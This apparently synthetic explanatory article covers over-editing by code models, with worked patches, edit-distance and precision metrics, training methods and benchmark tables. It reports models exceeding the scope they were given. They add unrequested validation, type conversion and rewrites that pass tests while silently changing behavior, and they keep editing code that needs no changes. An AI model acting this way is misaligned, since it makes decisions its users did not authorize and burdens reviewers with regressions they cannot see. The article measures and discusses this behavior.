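# Over-editing by code-generating models, and training them to make minimal changes

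## What is over-editing?

Over-editing is the tendency of language models to change more code than a request requires, even when the result works. For example, a programmer asks a model to correct one wrong number in a function. The model corrects it, but also renames a variable, adds input checks and rewrites a loop that already worked. The new code passes every test, but someone still has to read all the changes, and some of them may alter what the program does in cases that nobody tested.

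Three papers from 2026 give overlapping but slightly different definitions of over-editing. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan) defines it as a repair that works but changes more code than the smallest fix would. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu) uses the word for any tendency to change more than necessary, and studies patches to whole projects rather than the single functions used in *When Models Edit Too Much*. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues) describes models that regenerate large parts of a program when they could have understood the bug and corrected it in place. This last description implies that the model over-edits because it never located the bug. That may be true in some cases, but it is better to leave it out of the definition, because a model can find the exact faulty character, fix it, and then keep editing.

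### Diffs, tests and review

Programmers look at changes to code more often than at whole files. A diff lists the lines that differ between the old version and the new one, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line. A patch is a diff that somebody proposes to apply.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The suite passes if all the outputs match. Passing does not show how the code behaves on other inputs.

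On most projects, programmers submit a patch through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared code. Others can read the diff, see the test results and comment. In code review, a second programmer reads the diff and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Coding agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and make edits by themselves, now submit pull requests too.

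### Two patches for one bug

Here is a function that should add up each pair of neighbors in a list:

```
def pair_sums(xs):
    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 2)]
```

A list of three numbers has two neighboring pairs, so the loop should run `len(xs) - 1` times, but it stops one pair early. The project's only test, `pair_sums([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 5]`, fails because the function returns `[3]`.

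Patch A changes the 2 to a 1:

```
-    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 2)]
+    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 1)]
```

Patch B makes the same change and first inserts a line that drops missing values (`None`, in Python) and converts everything else to a floating-point number:

```
-    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 2)]
+    xs = [float(x) for x in xs if x is not None]
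+    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(len(xs) - 1)]
```

Both patches pass the test, even though Patch B returns `[3.0, 5.0]`, because Python treats 3 and 3.0 as equal.

Other inputs can reveal the difference between the patches. On `[1, None, 2]`, the original function and Patch A both stop with an error, while Patch B returns `[3.0]`, the sum of two numbers that were not adjacent in the list. Patch B also returns floating-point approximations when a caller passes exact decimal amounts, such as prices. The code's owner may want missing values skipped, or the error may have been useful because it exposed bad data at the point where it arrived. The person who requested the bug fix did not ask the model to make that decision, but the model made it in a line of Patch B that looks like routine tidying.

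### Wrong fixes, missing edits and requested rewrites

A wrong fix is a different fault from an over-edit, and it can be very small. Suppose a model replaces `len(xs) - 2` with `2`, a change about as short as Patch A. The loop then always runs twice, which gives the right answer for `[1, 2, 3]`, so the test passes, but the code fails for a list of any other length. People who work on automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Patches A and B pass the same test and do fix the bug, though Patch B also adds something.

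Under-editing means leaving out changes that the request requires. Zhu and colleagues planted two faults in 168 of their 400 repair tasks, and a model that corrects only one has under-edited. In the extreme case, the model returns the code unchanged. A patch can also over-edit and under-edit at once, for example by adding Patch B's conversion line but leaving the faulty 2 in place.

Some requests imply changes that they don't mention. If a programmer asks a model to rename a function, the model also has to update every call to that function, possibly in dozens of files. The resulting diff is long, but it isn't an over-edit, because the program would break without those changes. Whether a change is an over-edit depends on the task scope, meaning everything the request authorizes, including implied changes.

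The same reasoning covers refactoring, which is restructuring code without changing what it does. *CodeEditorBench* (2024), a benchmark for code editing, treats debugging (finding and fixing errors) and "polishing" (optimizing code without changing its function) as separate tasks. The instructions in *Can It Edit?* (2023), another such benchmark, may call for adding a feature, removing one, fixing a bug, or using a different kind of solution. A rewrite is the correct response when somebody wants a different kind of solution. Zhu and her co-authors therefore study only local repairs, leaving out architectural refactoring and feature work.

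The diff alone therefore can't show whether a patch is over-edited. If the request had been "fix the range, skip missing values and return floats", Patch B would be a good answer and Patch A would under-edit.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies coding agents that receive repeated refactoring requests, including for code that is already optimized, and calls their needless edits over-compliance. On a set of algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 spread its edits across the code, with only 3.74% falling in a region it had modified in an earlier turn. Three GPT models kept reworking the same places, with 22.9% to 25.5% of their edits falling in such regions. Over-compliance is closely related to over-editing, but here the user did ask for changes, and the sensible reply would have been that the code needed none.

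### How small is minimal?

If over-editing means changing more than the minimum, somebody has to say what the minimum is. Goel and colleagues set out three candidates.

The most literal standard of minimality is the global minimum, the patch with the fewest separate changes among all patches that pass the tests. Finding it requires searching through combinations of possible edits, and a real project has far too many. A weaker standard is 1-minimality. A patch is 1-minimal if undoing any single change in it makes the tests fail. Checking this takes one test run per change, but a group of changes might still be removable together. The semantic minimum is the smallest change in the program's behavior that satisfies a specification. It is arguably closest to what a maintainer cares about, but specifications precise enough to compute it rarely exist.

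Goel and colleagues use 1-minimality and illustrate it with an invented case. A function called `parse_date` raises an error on an empty string when it should return `None`. The developer's fix adds two lines. An agent submits a patch with four parts: a check on the input's type, the fix itself, a renamed local variable, and a debugging message left over from its investigation. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but the test still passes after undoing any one of the other three parts, so the patch is not 1-minimal.

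By the same procedure, Patch A is 1-minimal, but Patch B is not when checked line by line, because the test still passes without the conversion line. The wrong patch, whose loop always runs twice, is also 1-minimal, because "needed" here means only needed to pass a particular set of tests. The procedure can also label code as unneeded when it does something the developer wanted but no test checks. Goel and colleagues therefore treat their count of unneeded code as an upper limit on the true excess.

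The minimal repair is easier to identify in an artificial benchmark, where the researcher plants a bug in a working program and the smallest fix is to reverse it. But other repairs can be valid too. Zhu and colleagues had a person audit 100 passing repairs with unusually large edits. The auditor, who did not know which model had written each repair, judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear. On tasks like these, a large edit is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of over-editing.

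Diff size is a weaker sign of over-editing on whole projects, because agents often add tests and documentation along with the fix, and a reviewer may welcome these additions.

### A one-line bug and a 60-line repair

A real case is similar to `pair_sums`. Zhu and colleagues built their tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They damaged each reference solution in one or two small places and kept the damaged version only if it failed the tests. One of the resulting functions has an off-by-one error at a boundary. The researchers confirmed that changing a single line makes the function pass all five of the task's tests.

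GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validates the input, converts the data to a particular numeric type, masks entries that are not valid numbers, and recomputes a curve's values at a new set of points. It passes the same five tests.

Reversing the planted bug restores the benchmark's reference solution, which is a complete and accepted answer to the problem. GPT-5.4's additions go beyond that solution, which is a better reason to call the 60 lines unnecessary than the results of five tests. Input validation handles inputs that tests tend to leave out, so the tests would not show whether it was needed.

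Twenty leading models each received the same input five times. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task itself did not call for a large rewrite. Newer models did not consistently make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

### Why the extra lines matter

Most professional programming is maintenance of existing code that other code depends on. A reviewer has to work out what every changed line does and whether it is safe, so 60 changed lines take more attention to review than one. Each extra line could also cause a regression, breaking behavior that worked before, and the tests may not detect it. Existing code also reflects decisions, some of them undocumented, and a rewrite can undo one without anyone reconsidering it. For example, `pair_sums` stops on a missing value, and its author may have intended that.

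Tests expose an ordinary failed repair, but if an over-edit passes them, an evaluation that counts only passes will score it as a success.

### How training can change the size of an edit

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that some answers become more likely and others less. Three training methods appear often in research on over-editing, and `pair_sums` can illustrate how they differ.

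Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Each example pairs a prompt, such as the broken function and a request to fix it, with the answer the trainers want, such as Patch A. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer. The model does not make its own attempts during training, and nothing in the data marks Patch B as worse.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a copy of the model from before training, which discourages large departures from the original model. To build their pairs, Zhu and colleagues had the model write eight repairs for each buggy program, discarded those that failed the tests, and labeled the smallest remaining edit as better than the largest.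 By this rule, Patch A is better than Patch B even though both pass the tests.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using a numerical score, called the reward, for each of its attempts. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The training procedure scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Some versions also divide this difference by the spread of the scores.

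Suppose that a model makes four attempts at `pair_sums`: Patch A, Patch B, and two patches that fail the test. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.5. Patch A and Patch B are both 0.5 above it, so training reinforces them equally, including Patch B's needless conversion line. An edit penalty lowers the reward as the edit grows. If it takes 0.4 from Patch B's reward and nothing from Patch A's, Patch B's reward drops to 0.6 and the group's average to 0.4. Patch A is then 0.6 above the average and Patch B only 0.2. Training still favors Patch B over the failed patches, but it reinforces Patch A three times as strongly.

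## How is over-editing measured?

Most measures of over-editing compare a model's edit with the minimal repair, so they depend on benchmarks with planted bugs.

### Planting the bugs

Zhu and colleagues plant bugs by rule, drawing each change from a fixed list of 14 kinds, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, shifting a list index by one, replacing `mean` with `median`, or changing a whole number by one. The bug in `pair_sums`, where a 1 became a 2, would be of this last kind. The functions average 10.4 executable lines. About half of the minimal repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

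*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), or PDB, turns any coding dataset with tests into debugging tasks. A language model writes each bug, following instructions on the kind of fault to introduce and the lines it may change. PDB first tried rule-based bugs, but leading models scored at least 90% on both passing the tests and editing precisely, which left little room to compare them. Zhu and colleagues still chose rules because they give tighter control over the size and type of each bug.

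Bugs written by a model need more checking. PDB keeps a bug only if it makes the tests fail. If the bug spans several lines, PDB also restores parts of the original code and discards the bug if any partial restoration passes the tests, since restoring all the lines would then not be the smallest fix. For the longest bugs, up to 30 lines, it tries restoring only one line at a time. It then combines up to four bugs in one program, keeping them a few lines apart so that they are less likely to interact. PDB built 7,589 programs from the single-line bugs, then removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. Scores on the remaining 5,751 are therefore lower than they would be on an unfiltered sample.

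Ke and colleagues use 164 Python functions with hand-inserted bugs from the HumanEval-Fix benchmark. They add 352 programs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, into which a model inserted common logical errors.

Planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make. To check this, the PDB team mixed 100 of its programs with 100 from another benchmark, DebugBench, and asked experienced Python programmers which bugs a model had injected. They were right 55% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the team elsewhere describes DebugBench as synthetic too, so the programmers may have been comparing two kinds of artificial bug, and the result is only weak evidence that PDB's bugs are realistic.

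### Excess token edit distance

Zhu and colleagues' main measure counts changes to Python tokens, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets, not the word pieces that a language model produces. Changes to comments and layout don't count. Because the measure uses tokens instead of characters, replacing a long variable name adds no more to the total than replacing a short one.

The edit distance between two pieces of code is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the longer piece gives a normalized distance, *d*, between 0 and 1. If *C* is the buggy code, *G* the minimal repair and *M* the model's repair, then:

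```
excess = d(M, C) - d(G, C)
```

The body of `pair_sums` has 26 tokens. Patch A, the minimal repair, substitutes one of them. Its distance from the buggy code is therefore 1/26, or 0.038, and its excess is 0. Patch B makes the same substitution and inserts a line of 17 tokens, which brings the body to 43 tokens. Its distance is 18/43, or 0.419, and its excess is 0.380.

### Edit precision and bug recall

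PDB counts lines and has two scores. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that were needed, and recall is the share of the planted bugs that the model fixed:

```
precision = needed lines in successful fixes / all edited lines
recall    = bugs fixed / bugs planted
```

The scoring procedure first pairs each block of edited lines with the planted bug it appears to address. It then tests one bug at a time by combining the model's edit for that bug with the known fixes for all the others. A model that fixes one of two bugs gets a recall of 1/2, whereas an ordinary test run would fail.

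The procedure finds the needed lines by trying shorter and shorter stretches of the model's edit and keeping the shortest one that still passes. It caps the number of lines counted as needed at the length of the known fix plus a tolerance of two lines per bug on the single-line benchmark and one line per bug on the multi-line benchmark.

Patch B inserts the conversion and changes the `return` line. The tests pass, so its recall is 1. The search finds that the tests also pass with only the `return` change, so one of the two edited lines was needed and precision is 1/2. Without the search, PDB would count both lines as needed, because a tolerance of two lets it credit up to three lines.

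The tolerance is useful for a fix like this one:

```
    n = len(xs) - 1
    return [xs[i] + xs[i+1] for i in range(n)]
```

It uses two lines where Patch A uses one, but neither line works without the other, so PDB counts both as needed and gives the fix a precision of 1.

Precision also drops when a fix fails. A one-line edit that leaves the bug in place scores 0, as does a long rewrite that fails. A low average can therefore come from unneeded edits, failed fixes, or both.

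### Correct repairs within an edit budget

Ke and colleagues count a repair as a success only if it passes the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the reference repair. The edit cost is the number of inserted, deleted or replaced lines, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. They report results for *p* = 1, 1.5 and 2.

Patch A changes one line and Patch B changes two, which is twice the minimum. Patch B fails at *p* = 1 and *p* = 1.5 and passes at *p* = 2. The two-line fix above, which PDB scores as perfectly precise, gets the same results as Patch B. When the reference repair is a single line, *p* = 1.5 is no more lenient than *p* = 1, because edits are counted in whole lines.

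The full name of the measure is fix_p@k, where *k* is the number of attempts the model gets. If the model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them meet the condition, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

```
fix_p@k = 1 - choose(n - c, k) / choose(n, k)
```

Here `choose(n, k)` is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts from *n*. The four attempts in the previous section were Patch A, Patch B and two patches that fail the test. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. The ordinary pass rate is then 1/2, but fix_1@1 is 1/4 because only Patch A qualifies. With *k* = 2, the pass rate is 5/6 and fix_1@2 is 1/2.

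Counting changed lines can miss an unnecessary edit within a line that had to change anyway. Suppose a model put Patch B's conversion inside the `return` line, writing `float(xs[i]) + float(xs[i+1])`. The patch would change only one line, so it would pass at *p* = 1 and have a precision of 1, although it would still return unrequested floating-point numbers. Token distance detects the addition, giving an excess of 0.180.

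### Added cognitive complexity

A short patch can still make code harder to follow, for example by putting one condition inside another. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report added cognitive complexity, using a score from the code-analysis company SonarSource that adds points for branches and loops, and extra points when they are nested. The added complexity is the score of the model's repair minus that of the minimal repair.

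This measure can give different scores to code that does the same thing. Patch B removes missing values inside a list comprehension, which adds 0 points if the counter looks only for ordinary `for` and `if` statements. An ordinary loop containing an `if` would add three points: one for the loop, one for the `if`, and one for the nesting.

### Measures that need no reference repair

*Can It Edit?* introduced an early measure, ExcessCode, which is the share of changed lines that the tests never run, counting only edits that pass. It can detect a new branch for a case that no test covers, but it misses unnecessary lines that the tests do run. For example, the test for `pair_sums` runs Patch B's conversion line, so Patch B's ExcessCode is 0.

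*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's patch directly with the buggy code. Its main measure, average edit distance, is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two, after removing comments and standardizing whitespace. The distance is 1 for Patch A and about 46 for Patch B, which changes one digit and adds a 44-character line and a line break.

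The second measure, code consistency rate, is the share of lines in the patched code that also appear in the buggy code. Patch A scores 1/2 because only the `def` line is unchanged, and Patch B scores 1/3. So even a perfect repair of a two-line function scores poorly. The rate also ignores deletions, so a patch that removes half of a function and leaves the rest alone scores 100%.

The table gives all these scores for `pair_sums`, along with those of the wrong patch from the previous section, whose loop always runs twice.

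| Measure | Patch A | Patch B | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess token edit distance | 0 | 0.380 | 0.154 |
| Edit precision | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bug recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit cost relative to the minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character edit distance | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Code consistency rate | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| ExcessCode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong patch never scores worse than Patch B, because all these measures rely on the tests to reject incorrect code, and `pair_sums` has only one test. Better tests let fewer wrong patches through. The PDB team checked 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests against the full hidden tests on LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and four (1.85%) failed.

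### Do programmers agree with the scores?

Zhu and colleagues asked three programmers, each with five to ten years of experience, to compare 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests. The programmers did not see the scores or model names. For each pair, they chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

Excess edit distance matched the majority's choice in 94.8% of decided cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity matched it less often, in 72.7% and 69.2% of cases, even after the researchers left out pairs with equal complexity scores. The study was small, and the programmers were acquaintances of the researchers. It recorded which patch looked easier to review, but not how long a review took or whether the reviewer caught mistakes.

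In the audit of 100 large edits described in the previous section, 82.3% of the edits the auditor could judge contained unnecessary changes (95% confidence interval: 73.5% to 88.6%). Using a high excess distance to classify a single patch as over-edited would therefore be wrong about one time in six.

For PDB, experienced programmers rated patches from 1 to 5 on how targeted they were. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with edit precision, where 1 would mean that both put the patches in the same order. Among inspected patches that fixed every planted bug but had imperfect precision, two-thirds had changed code that was already correct. In 1.9% of cases, the extra edit fixed a real bug in the reference solution that the original dataset had missed, but it still lowered the model's precision score.

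Recall was less reliable, because heavy rewriting can lower it even when a model has fixed every bug. The team inspected some of the patches that passed the tests but had imperfect recall, and found that 70% were functionally correct. These correct patches had moved or rewritten so much code that the procedure could not match their edits to the planted bugs.

Yang and colleagues studied 50 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science chose the more reasonable of two patches that passed the tests. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each metric agreed with the annotators' choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On randomly chosen pairs, kappa was 0.65 to 0.87 for character edit distance, but only 0.36 to 0.51 for the number of changed lines.

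A second round used pairs on which the measures disagreed. Character distance still did well, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.84, while the kappas for line counts fell to around zero. Selecting for disagreement exaggerates this gap, so the random pairs are the fairer comparison. The annotators were also told to avoid unnecessary modifications, so their choices show that character distance tracks that standard, but not that programmers would apply it unprompted. Zhu and colleagues' question about ease of review is better evidence on that point.

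### Where the scores mislead

CodeBLEU, a common similarity score designed for generated code, can rate the larger of two edits as the smaller one. It gives credit for sequences of code that two programs share. Zhu and colleagues found cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini fixed the bugs with a small patch that also renamed some variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated the rewrites as the smaller edits because they left long stretches of text intact, while each renamed variable broke up several matching sequences.

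CodeBLEU also rated some model patches as smaller than the known minimal repair, which Zhu and colleagues consider a flaw. Their own measure can do the same, but for a clearer reason. The reference repair reverses a planted bug, so it is always small but not always the smallest possible fix. In a training experiment, 8.5% of correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference did. The choice among edit distances seems to matter less. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment's comparison using distances based on lines and on syntax trees, the trained models ranked in the same order.

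Ratios hide the absolute size of an edit. Patch B's conversion line gives an excess of 0.380 in a function of 26 tokens. In the longest function in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, which has 364 tokens, the same line and the same one-token fix would give about 0.044, although a reviewer would have just as much new code to read. The normalized distance also levels off as edits grow. Adding ten lines like Patch B's to `pair_sums` would give an excess of 0.83, and adding twenty would give only 0.89. In Ke and colleagues' measure, *p* = 2 allows one extra line when the minimal repair is one line, but ten extra lines when it is ten. Raw counts, such as character distance, are instead high whenever a bug needs a long fix, even if the model changes nothing else.

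Scores that cover only passing repairs can make a weak model look better than it is. If it solves only the easiest tasks, its average leaves out the harder ones, where it might have over-edited. Zhu and colleagues trained one model that passed only 45.8% of tasks with unfamiliar types of bug, yet it had the lowest average excess of the four they compared, at −0.008. Such an average should be reported with the pass rate. Another solution is to compare two models only on tasks that both solved, as Zhu and colleagues do when they test the effect of reasoning. Fix_p@k avoids the problem by counting every failed repair as a failure.

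Outside these benchmarks, researchers rarely know the minimal repair. A real bug may come with the developer's own fix, but that is only one acceptable answer, and it may include other changes. Yang and colleagues' measures need no reference repair, so they work on real bugs, but they can't distinguish a necessarily long fix from a short one with unnecessary changes added. A request to add a feature or restructure a program may have no single smallest answer to compare with.

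## How much do current models over-edit?

Most leading models change more code than necessary when they fix a small bug in a single function. The average excess is about seven times larger for the model that over-edits most than for the one that over-edits least. On whole projects, coding agents submit patches about twice as long as the developers' own, but most of the extra edits are tests and documentation.

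### Single functions under an ordinary prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested leading models in 50 settings on their 400 repair tasks. Many models appear twice, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The default prompt described what the function should do, showed the buggy code, and ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." On average, 81.5% of repairs passed the tests, and the passing repairs had an excess edit distance of 0.195.

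The table gives results for 13 models with reasoning switched on. Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes all the tests.

| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.912 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.912 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.898 | 0.094 | 0.13 |
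| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 0.875 | 0.100 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 0.850 | 0.149 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.763 | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.823 | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 0.770 | 0.344 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.723 | 0.395 | 2.31 |
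| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.713 | 0.438 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5's excess is just over four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. For a one-token fix in a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, an excess of 0.299 would mean about 48 needlessly inserted tokens, or nearly three lines like the conversion line in Patch B. An excess of 0.075 would be about nine tokens, or half of such a line.

Models that passed more tasks also tended to make smaller edits, so a high pass rate does not seem to require over-editing. But models with similar pass rates can over-edit by different amounts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium both passed about 80% of the tasks, yet GPT-5.5's excess was 0.299 and Mistral Medium's was 0.132.

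The wording of the prompt may have raised all these scores. A model could read "fix and complete" as a request to add things, especially when it appears next to a description of everything the function should do. Every model received the same prompt, though, so its wording casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the differences between models.

Newer versions do not always edit less. Without reasoning, Anthropic's Sonnet models improved steadily, from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's models got worse, from 0.201 for V3 to 0.235 for V3.1 and 0.275 for V3.2. OpenAI's rose from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.397 for GPT-5, then fell to 0.327 for GPT-5.4 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5.

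These averages combine many precise repairs with some very large ones. In a bigger run, five leading models each tried to repair 2,000 damaged functions, and 8,195 of the 10,000 attempts passed. About 32% of the passing repairs had no excess, 43% had an excess of up to 0.3, and 25% had more. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more, although it made a fifth of the attempts.

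### Scores when the prompt asks for minimal edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB) prompts every model to make minimal edits, so its scores measure the over-editing that remains despite that instruction. The table shows results for nine models on the 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, all as percentages.

| Model | Programs passing tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
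| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 64.8 | 56.6 | 72.7 |
| Grok Code Fast | 58.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0 | 51.7 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |

No model exceeds 72% precision, and the ranking by precision is very different from the ranking by pass rate. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking has the highest pass rate but the second-lowest precision. Qwen3-Coder-480B is seventh by pass rate and third by precision.

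Failed fixes also lower precision, but they can't explain why GPT-5.1-Codex ranks last. It passes about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet its precision is 32 points lower. The gap must come mainly from unneeded edits, or from rewrites so extensive that the scoring procedure couldn't match them to the planted bugs.

On the full set of 7,589 programs, which includes the easy ones, the best precision is 78.1% and GPT-5.1-Codex's is 50.3%, but the models rank in the same order.

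The PDB team also built a set of 484 programs with longer bugs, which it calls PDB-Wild. Of these, 256 come from collections of programming problems and contain bugs up to four lines long. The other 228 use source files from six software projects. These files have a median length of 378 lines and contain bugs up to 30 lines long. Each program has up to three bugs.

| Model on PDB-Wild | Programs passing tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
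|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 58.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 65.3 | 50.5 | 62.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6 | 37.1 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.5 passes about as many programs as Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than Claude Opus 4.7, but its precision is 17 points lower than theirs. Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage because it wrote the bugs in the project files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote none of them and had the same precision.

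Gemini 3.1 Pro does better here than in Zhu and colleagues' table, where its excess was about twice that of Opus 4.7. The instruction to edit minimally may explain some of the difference, because some models respond to it more strongly than others.

### Agents' patches and developers' patches

On whole projects, researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the one the project's developers wrote. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests for checking a fix.

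Hard issues tend to need longer patches, so a fair comparison pairs each agent's patch with the developers' patch for the same issue. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) describes how to make this comparison with ratios. If the developers changed two files and the agent changed four, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means only that the counts match, since the agent may have changed different files.

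*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the corresponding developer patches. In the median system, the patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' patches. Their cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, was 44% higher.

Goel and colleagues found almost the same ratio with newer models and also examined the extra edits. They ran 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, they analyzed 6,728 patches that passed the tests. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Outside test files, the ratio fell to 1.09.

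An edit counted as extra if it changed a test file or if undoing it did not make the benchmark's tests fail. By this definition, 61% of the extra edits changed tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting.

A reviewer has to read the tests that agents add, but there is good reason not to count them all as waste. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the repaired code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

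The researchers applied the same check to each block of changed code. On average, 88.7% of the agents' blocks were necessary to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, though GPT-6 Astra did so only narrowly. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no significant difference. Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash left more.

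The agents' small lead over the developers depends on the definition of "needed". Goel and colleagues also tried a definition that gives credit to a block if it changes the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch, and the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 points behind. But this definition favors the developers, because their code naturally behaves like their own patch. Only 3% of the developers' blocks counted as unneeded under this definition. The safest reading is that agents and developers are close.

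Undoing whole blocks can also miss over-editing next to the fix. In Patch B, the conversion line sits directly above the corrected `return` line, so the two form one block. Undoing that block brings back the bug, so all of Patch B would count as needed. Line counts include such additions, and outside test files the median model changes only 9% more lines than the developers, so unneeded lines inside blocks are unlikely to make the typical agent's patch much longer than a developer's.

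These results are compatible with the large excesses on single functions, because those are measured against the smallest known repair of a planted bug, while agents' patches are compared with developers' patches. Developers' patches also contain code that the tests don't require, so an agent can match a developer and still change more than necessary.

Agents add more code on larger tasks. Goel and colleagues analyzed 932 successful patches from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, most of which call for new features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits in these patches, and tests made up 26%. The share of code blocks that were needed was similar for agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%). Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and the share of needed code was −0.59). On SWE-bench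 Verified, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Extra files and removable lines

The software that runs a model can affect patch size more than the choice of model. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared several agents running Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Agents that took the models through a fixed sequence of steps produced patches of 22 to 23 changed lines, in about one file. OpenHands, which lets the model choose its own steps, averaged 474 lines and about four new files per patch with Claude 3.5, and 331 lines and about two new files with GPT-4o.

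The same study grouped tasks by difficulty, which is a looser control than comparing patches for the same issue. On moderate tasks, SWE-agent changed an average of 119 lines with Claude 3.5 and 163 with GPT-4o, while developers typically changed 20 to 40. Both models are now old, so these counts are a poor guide to current agents.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found that OpenHands patches changed an average of 11.4 files, only 4.5 of which were Python files, while SWE-agent patches changed an average of 3.0 files. These averages aren't adjusted for what each task required. A few very large patches may also have raised the OpenHands average, since OpenHands patches with security vulnerabilities changed an average of 344 files.

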